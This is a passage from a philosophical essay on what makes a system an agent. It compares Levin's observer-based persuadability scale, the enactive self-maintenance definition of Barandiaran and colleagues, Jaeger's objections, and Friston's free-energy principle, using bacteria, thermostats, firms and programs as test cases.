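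Because Levin's version of the claim takes effort into account, a quick way to rewire pigeons' brains would put pigeons next to clocks on his scale. The same would go for people. Suppose a shop starts selling a £5 device that makes anyone nearby do whatever its owner wants. Talking a neighbour into moving his car might take ten minutes, and the device takes a second, so treating him as someone to reason with is now an inefficient way to control him. If agency consisted in the efficiency of that approach, he would have lost most of his agency when the device went on sale, even if nobody ever used one on him.

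The device might well take away his agency while it was controlling him. Wong contrasts someone who raises a hand to greet a friend with someone whose hand rises because of a magnetic pulse to the brain, and only the first person is acting. But whether he loses his agency depends on what the device is doing to him, not on the price.

One reply is that the £5 price leaves out the years somebody spent finding out how brains work. Counting that effort helps at first, but it becomes negligible per device if the inventor sells a billion of them. Dennett's Martians, who could predict us using physics, raise the same difficulty, since what is hard for us might be easy for them.

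A better reply is that such a device would be easy to use only if it relied on the neighbour's own capacity to act towards goals. Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked that an experimenter who stimulates the motor areas of the brain sets off movements but not a purpose. To make the neighbour move his car, the owner of a device that worked this way would have to specify every step to the door, every turn of the steering wheel and what to do about the cyclist, which would be exhausting. An easier device would give the neighbour the purpose of moving the car and leave him to pursue it by whatever means the situation required, though one might well deny that the goal was his own.

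An observer's tools can also be too limited to reveal a system's agency. A sailor shipwrecked among people whose language he doesn't speak can't persuade them by argument, but they are just as rational before he learns it as after.

### Rewards and reasons

Levin puts training by reward and persuasion by argument on the same scale, with persuasion further along. He says that persuasion needs a system that can understand an argument and be moved by it, not just triggered by a signal. That sounds like a difference in kind as well as in degree. For example, a bribe can get someone to say that a bridge is safe, but only something that looks like evidence can get her to believe it.

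The order isn't reliable either. A smoker may accept every argument for giving up but carry on until the price rises, and a devout person may refuse any reward but change her life after reading a book. If we rank people by the most efficient way to change their behaviour, an official who will sign anything for £50 belongs near the pigeon, while his honest colleague, who has to hear the arguments, belongs at the far end. Yet the corrupt official is no less an agent for being worse at his job. Levin can avoid this result by asking whether argument works on the official at all, and he could give the same reply about the pigeon whose brain someone can rewire.

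"Control" is a strange word for persuading someone with good reasons. A swindler has more control over a gullible customer than over a careful one, who will accept only good reasons. If she is careful enough, he can't persuade her at all, and she may talk him out of the fraud. Her ability to assess reasons makes her harder to control by argument, yet that ability is supposed to put people at the far end of the scale. The problem is mainly with control and less with prediction, because an observer who knows which reasons are good can still predict what she will accept.

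Many philosophers would define agency as the ability to assess reasons. Wong describes the standard view, that agents act for reasons, and Elizabeth Anscombe's test, that an action is intentional if the agent can say why she did it. A pigeon fails that test however well it responds to rewards. But Wong also reports growing doubts about making healthy adult humans the standard, and some philosophers credit some single-celled organisms with a primitive kind of agency. It seems more accurate to say that responding to rewards and responding to reasons are separate abilities, and that a system can have much of one and little of the other.

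Segall reported on his blog, Footnotes2Plato, that Levin stressed the importance of good relationships with systems, not just prediction and control, and warned that miscategorising a system could lead to serious moral lapses as well as wasted effort. Segall was a little worried that Levin also talked about maximising the efficiency of our interactions.

The warning about moral lapses makes the claim more humane but doesn't support its strong version. Suppose a farmer treats an animal as a machine, and this gives him all the prediction and control he wants. If he has still wronged the animal by putting it in the wrong category, then something about the animal made the category wrong, and his success didn't reveal it.

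### Which version survives

The strong version can be revised to handle most of these cases. The observer has to compare the agent model with its best rivals, which deals with the broken thermostat, and try new interventions, which deals with the dummy and the coin game. She also has to know about the spy's secret aims, ask which methods work at all instead of which takes the least effort, and open Block's machine to see what happens when she alters its parts.

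After these repairs, however, the claim hardly depends on the observer. It is now about how the system would respond to a wide range of changes inside and around it, and an observer who predicts those responses succeeds because of what the system is like. Similarly, a bridge can be strong enough to carry ten tonnes even if no lorry ever crosses it, and a driver who crosses safely learns about a strength the bridge already had.

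That leaves the weak version, which is all a biologist needs to justify training cells. The evidence is weaker the more easily something other than an agent could have produced the same success. A voice that answers sensibly through a closed door is excellent evidence that someone is behind it, but the same voice from a ventriloquist's dummy is very poor evidence that the dummy is an agent, because the ventriloquist can produce it.

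The weak version doesn't define agency. A torpedo will pass many of these tests. Describing it as pursuing a target predicts its path better than simpler descriptions do, it follows the ship through turns, and it changes course if someone alters its target setting. Taylor could still object that the goal belongs to the navy rather than to the torpedo.

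## Agency as the system's own self-maintenance

Taylor could say that the torpedo's goal belongs to the navy partly because the torpedo gains nothing from hitting the ship and is destroyed when it does. A bacterium, by contrast, stays alive by swimming towards sugar. Some philosophers and biologists think this is what makes the bacterium an agent. On their view, a system is an agent because of how it is organised, whether or not anybody observes it or finds it useful to call it an agent. Many of them call their approach *enactive*. It grew out of the theory of autopoiesis and Weber and Varela's later claim that organisms have purposes of their own.

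### Why staying alive isn't enough

Autopoiesis means self-production, which a cell either achieves or doesn't, so the definition applies equally to a well-fed cell and a starving one until the starving one dies. In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, Di Paolo (2005) argued that the definition therefore can't account for things going better or worse for a living cell. He added *adaptivity*, a system's ability to detect that its state is heading towards the limits of survival and reverse that trend before reaching them.

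Suppose a bacterium holds 40 units of a nutrient, uses 2 units a minute and dies when it has only 10 left. Without food, it will die in 15 minutes. A cell that is merely robust will carry on as before until then, while an adaptive one will change how it swims when its supply begins to fall. Both cells are autopoietic for the full 15 minutes.

Adaptivity alone isn't enough to identify an agent, because a thermostat also responds to a trend before it goes too far. On the enactive view, a bacterium differs from a thermostat because its own survival is at stake.

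### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), built these ideas into a definition with three conditions.

The first condition is *individuality*, that an agent must mark itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a pen and a lamp form a "workplace" only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. The processes in a cell form a unit whether or not anyone groups them, because they depend on one another and would run down if separated. Barandiaran and colleagues argue that without such units, we would face the same regress of observers that threatened Maturana's account. The regress implies that some individuals must exist without an observer, but not that all agents must, since one self-made observer could pick out any number of other systems.

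The second condition, *interactional asymmetry*, is that an agent must be the source of its own activity. One might say that an agent supplies the energy for what it does, but a gliding bird gets most of its energy from the wind. One might instead look for changes in the agent that regularly come before changes outside it. But apart from a split second at the start, someone who dives off a cliff looks much like someone who falls off. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say that an agent changes the conditions under which it and its surroundings affect each other. In a slightly simplified form, their equations are:

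dS/dt = F(S, E, Q)

dE/dt = G(S, E, Q)

Δp = H(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The first two equations treat the system and the environment alike, but the third does not, because it lets the system change some of the conditions, though only at certain times. For example, a diver changes her conditions when she uses her leg muscles to push off from the ground that supports her, and gravity then pulls her down.

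The third condition is *normativity*, which requires the activity to serve a norm that comes from the system's own organisation. A bacterium can fail to find food, and will die if it keeps failing, whereas a planet can't fail to follow the law of gravity. Parkinson's tremors come from the patient's own body but serve no norm, so they aren't actions. When a cat warms her kitten, the kitten's need for warmth supplies a norm, but the cat is the one acting.

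### The bacterium, the flame, the thermostat and the program

Barandiaran and colleagues use a bacterium as their example of a minimal agent. Their conditions can also be applied to three other systems.

| System | Does it mark itself off by maintaining itself? | Does it change how it interacts with its surroundings? | Does its own continued existence set the norm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards sugar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
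| Candle flame | Partly | No | No |
| Thermostat | No | Arguably | No |
| Program that books flights | No | Yes | No |

The bacterium finds sugar by the tumbling and swimming that Thompson described. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that it has no information about space and detects only whether something is increasing or decreasing. Like the navigator in the submarine, it can't tell where it is going. Barandiaran and colleagues still treat its goal as more than our description, because the sugar keeps the bacterium alive however we describe it.

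Barandiaran and colleagues' table of examples specifies a bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism. This restriction matters because the common gut bacterium *E. coli* also swims towards some chemicals that it can't use as food. One could call that a mistake by the bacterium's own standard, but it also suggests that the swimming works rather like a reflex, happening whether or not the cell benefits. They leave open how to treat useful behaviour produced this way, so the favourite example of a minimal agent is less clear than it looks.

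A candle flame helps to sustain itself, which brings it closer to being an agent than one might expect. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the vapour burns and produces more heat, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (2026), the biologist distinguished organisms from flames and hurricanes by saying that organisms reinvest energy in their own organisation, whereas a flame just dissipates it. This isn't quite right, since some of the flame's heat produces the vapour it burns next. Di Paolo's adaptivity gives a better reason for excluding the flame, which does nothing to keep itself burning when the wax is running out.

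A thermostat regulates a room's temperature, but it lasts just as well in a cold room as in a warm one. Nothing happens to a program if it books a flight to the wrong city. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system shouldn't be treated as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for instance by maximising a function someone else chose. That would exclude most of the programs that computer scientists call agents.

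### Jaeger's case against Levin

In 2024, Jaeger attacked Levin's framework in a blog post called "Why TAME is lame". Segall, replying on Footnotes2Plato, found the post's tone needlessly personal and took its main scientific complaint to be that Levin exaggerates the importance of bioelectric fields in development and especially in evolution. If Jaeger is right, this undermines Levin's biology, but his scale of persuadability might still hold, because cells could be trainable even if electricity had little to do with it.

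Jaeger's more basic disagreement is about whether organisms and machines belong on the same scale. In the 2026 interview, he says that defining intelligence as problem solving is a recent idea, dating from around the Second World War, and that it leaves out finding the problem. He calls chess a small world because the rules fix every legal move. Organisms live in a large world, where the cues are ambiguous and nobody has defined the problem, so they have to judge what is relevant before they can solve anything.

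Jaeger thinks that even a bacterium can do this in a basic way, without thinking about it. It has to work to keep existing, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A computer doesn't have to work to exist, so nothing is good or bad for it, and people have to supply its values and tasks. He regards what the industry calls AI agents as software with a task list.

Jaeger doesn't separate what matters to a system for its own sake from the system's ability to work out what matters for a task, though a system can have one without the other. A lawyer who reads ten thousand documents for a client has to judge which are relevant, although she may not care who wins. A coding program told that a website is slow also has to work out which of the site's ten thousand files matter, and such programs now do this routinely. Jaeger may be right that nothing is at stake for the program, but it doesn't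 follow that the program can't judge relevance. To establish that, he would need to show that the lawyer can judge relevance only because she is alive.

A machine's values coming from outside also can't be decisive, since natural selection gave the bacterium its preference for sugar. The difference is that the bacterium dies if it never finds any. Jaeger accepts that someone might one day build a device with this kind of stake, but thinks it would need a radically different design from present computers and won't come soon.

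Levin's side rejects the sharp division. *Machines All the Way Up and Cognition All the Way Down* (2025) argues that neither a purely mechanical account nor a dualism of machine and mind can explain how mechanism and agency fit together in biology. In the *Noema* essay, Levin says that both kinds of description suit non-living systems too. In an interview with Thought Economics, he discusses why cognition may have come before life. If it did, self-maintenance can't be what makes cognition possible. But that claim needs a convincing example of a non-living thing with cognition, and the self-sorting numbers aren't one.

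Levin and Jaeger could both be partly right, because a machine might be as easy to train as a pigeon and still have nothing at stake in what it does.

### The free-energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed a more mathematical account of how living things persist. His *free-energy principle* starts from the fact that an organism stays within a small range of the states it could be in. A person's temperature, for example, is nearly always close to 37 °C. The theory measures how surprising a state is by

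surprise = −ln p

where p is the probability of finding the system in that state. If someone's temperature is normal 99% of the time, a normal reading has a surprise of 0.01. A fever so high that it occurs one time in a million has a surprise of 13.8. To persist is to keep surprise low on average.

An organism can't calculate its surprise directly, because that would require taking account of every possible cause of what it senses. But it can reduce a quantity called *free energy*, which is never smaller than the surprise:

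free energy = surprise + error

Here the error is the gap between the organism's estimate of what is causing its sensations and the best possible estimate. The organism can reduce free energy by improving its estimate, which looks like perception, or by changing what it senses, which looks like action.

But a pendulum also stays within a small range of states. If it hangs in a draughty room, it will nearly always be close to vertical, so an angle of 45 degrees is very surprising by the same formula. When someone pushes it that far, it swings back and its surprise falls. If keeping surprise low is enough for having beliefs and goals, then pendulums have them, which is a kind of animism. If talk of beliefs and goals is only a useful way to describe such systems, then the same is true for people, which is instrumentalism. Both conclusions conflict with the enactive view that bacteria really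 have goals and pendulums don't.

van Es (2020), in *Living models or life modelled?*, chooses instrumentalism about the models, and distinguishes those that scientists use to understand organisms from those that organisms might use to find their way around. This doesn't have to make anyone's goals unreal. It means only that the fit of a scientist's model isn't what makes them real.

Critics of the free energy principle often accuse its defenders of confusing the map with the territory. Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston (2022), in *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy*, reply that the accusation is itself a fallacy. In their view, the principle is a scientist's map of things that behave as if they had maps of their own. This is a fair description of the theory, but a pendulum also behaves as if it had a map, so the description doesn't help to tell agents from other things.

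A blog post called *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* makes the simpler objection that a principle that applies to all living things by definition can't show whether a particular animal learns a model of its surroundings. Similarly, Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing the laws of motion, applies to stars, but it would be nonsense to say that stars burn hydrogen because of it.

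*A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* offers DishBrain as a case where the principle proved useful. Researchers grew human or rodent neurons on a grid of electrodes and connected them to a simulated game of *Pong*, in which the cells' activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal when the paddle hit the ball and an irregular one when it missed. The principle predicts that the cells will come to act in ways that avoid the irregular signal, and the researchers reported apparent learning within five minutes. This is a good reason to think the principle can suggest experiments, but it isn't evidence that keeping surprise low amounts to agency, since the pendulum keeps surprise low without learning anything.

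The choice between animism and instrumentalism is therefore a problem only for people who want the principle to explain agency by itself. A principle can apply to both pendulums and people, as the law of gravity does, without implying that both are agents. A defender can add a condition, for example that the system's processes keep one another going and would run down if separated. But that condition, rather than the principle, then distinguishes people from pendulums, and the enactive view started with it.

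Combining the two theories isn't easy either. In *Laying down a forking path*, Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer argue that people who try to combine them often ignore the difference between a system's structure, which keeps changing, and its *organisation*, the relations that must hold for it to be that kind of system. Autopoiesis requires a system to produce its own boundary, but identifying a statistical boundary between inside and outside doesn't show whether the system produces it.

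### What observers still have to choose

The enactive account doesn't entirely succeed in making agency independent of observers. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often decides whether something counts as a condition of the interaction or as one more variable in it. For example, if a modeller treats "furnace on" as a condition that determines how fast a room warms, the thermostat changes the conditions and satisfies the second requirement. If she treats it as a variable like the temperature, the thermostat is just one of several things that affect one another, even though the furnace does the same thing in both models. Abel and colleagues adapted this definition when they argued that agency depends on a frame.

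The boundary raises a similar problem. Processes belong to one individual if each depends on another and helps to keep another going. In a Winnipeg winter, a householder depends on her heating, and the heating depends on her to pay for gas and call the plumber. Whether they form one individual depends on the time span the observer chooses, because she would survive an hour without the furnace but perhaps not a week.

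Even with these choices, much of the judgement depends on facts about the system. An experiment can show whether a cell's membrane decays when its metabolism stops, and the result doesn't depend on who runs it. The observer chooses how strong a dependence has to be and how soon it has to show. Cells pass on almost any reasonable choice and thermostats fail on most, so the choice again matters mainly for cases in between.

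### Hybrids, firms and programs

DishBrain's neurons are alive and maintain themselves, but the researchers feed them whether or not they hit the ball in *Pong*. The 2009 definition can accommodate this because it defines a system as an agent for a particular interaction. Each neuron may be an agent when it regulates what crosses its membrane, even though the culture isn't one when it plays *Pong*. This is consistent, but it denies the culture agency in the only activity that led people to ask whether it was an agent.

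A hybrid can also begin as a living thing. In *The Cyborg Myth*, a talk given in Vienna, Jaeger (2026) opposes the hope of prolonging life indefinitely through technology like neural implants. One argument for this hope is that engineers could replace a brain's neurons one at a time with devices that do the same job, leaving the person unchanged. In the *Brain Inspired* interview, Jaeger answers that nobody can list everything a neuron does, because that depends on its history and surroundings. A shipwright, by contrast, knows exactly what each plank of a ship is for.

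That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could carry out the replacement, but it doesn't show where agency would stop. Jaeger grants that someone with a few artificial neurons would be the same person, at least for a while, and expects a gradual failure as more neurons are replaced. The difference between an organism and a machine can be real without a sharp border, like the difference between stubble and a beard, but then a half-replaced brain would not clearly be either.

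Firms look like a counterexample because they seem to have goals but have no body to maintain. They are a problem for autopoiesis, which requires a physical boundary, but less of a problem for the 2009 definition, which doesn't mention being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues say that the interdependent processes can be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. In a bakery, for example, sales pay the bakers, who make the bread it sells. If sales fall, the bakery changes its prices or closes.

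In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk compares the enactive definition of agency with the traditional one based on intentions, and argues that only the enactive one can show that groups and human-machine systems are autonomous agents. Stapleton and Froese (2015) set a stricter requirement for groups. They hold that a genuine collective agent needs agency both in the whole and in its parts. The bakery would meet this requirement, since bakers are agents. But once social habits count as self-maintenance, it becomes hard to exclude things like a chain letter, which gets people to make copies that lead others to copy it too.

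Software is the hardest case. Suppose a program does odd jobs online and uses its earnings to rent the server it runs on. It takes more work when money is short, and if it can't pay, it stops for good. The program has something at stake, and the program, the jobs and the rent keep one another going, so by the 2009 definition it is at least a candidate for agency. Now suppose its owner starts paying the rent. The code is the same, and the program takes the same jobs in the same way, but its work no longer keeps it running, so it has apparently stopped being an agent. Levin's efficiency test had a similar problem with pigeons and easy brain control.

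### Whether self-maintenance explains agency or only life

*Living systems*, which compares the enactive approach with Maturana's, asks whether living beings differ so much from the rest of nature that we need the language of purpose to describe them, when we avoid it for everything else. Living beings maintain themselves and rocks do not, but it is less clear that self-maintenance is the same thing as agency.

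Someone who sweats on a hot day changes how her body exchanges heat with the air, which helps keep her alive. Sweating therefore seems to meet all three conditions, yet hardly anyone would call it something she does, the way opening a window is. Opening a window also keeps her cool, but it differs from sweating in that she could have turned on a fan instead, or put up with the heat because the baby was asleep. The definition doesn't mention that kind of flexibility.

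Agents also act in ways that don't maintain them. A Pacific salmon stops eating when it enters fresh water, swims upstream, spawns and dies. If its own continued existence set the norm, the journey would be a mistake. A hunger striker, who knowingly risks her life, is an even clearer agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues can account for the hunger striker because they allow norms that come from maintaining habits or a coherent way of behaving, not only from biological survival. She may be preserving herself as the kind of person who doesn't give in. This is plausible, but it weakens the theory, because their definition requires only that an action help to maintain *some* of the processes that make up the system. The salmon's swimming helps to maintain itself, at least for a few weeks. If that is enough, almost any persistent activity sets its own norm.

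Self-maintenance, which the torpedo and the thermostat lack, is a good explanation of how a goal can belong to a system rather than to its designer. It doesn't explain how well the system can pursue that goal. A bacterium's survival depends on what it does, yet it can do little except swim and tumble, while a chess program can beat any human even though losing does it no harm.
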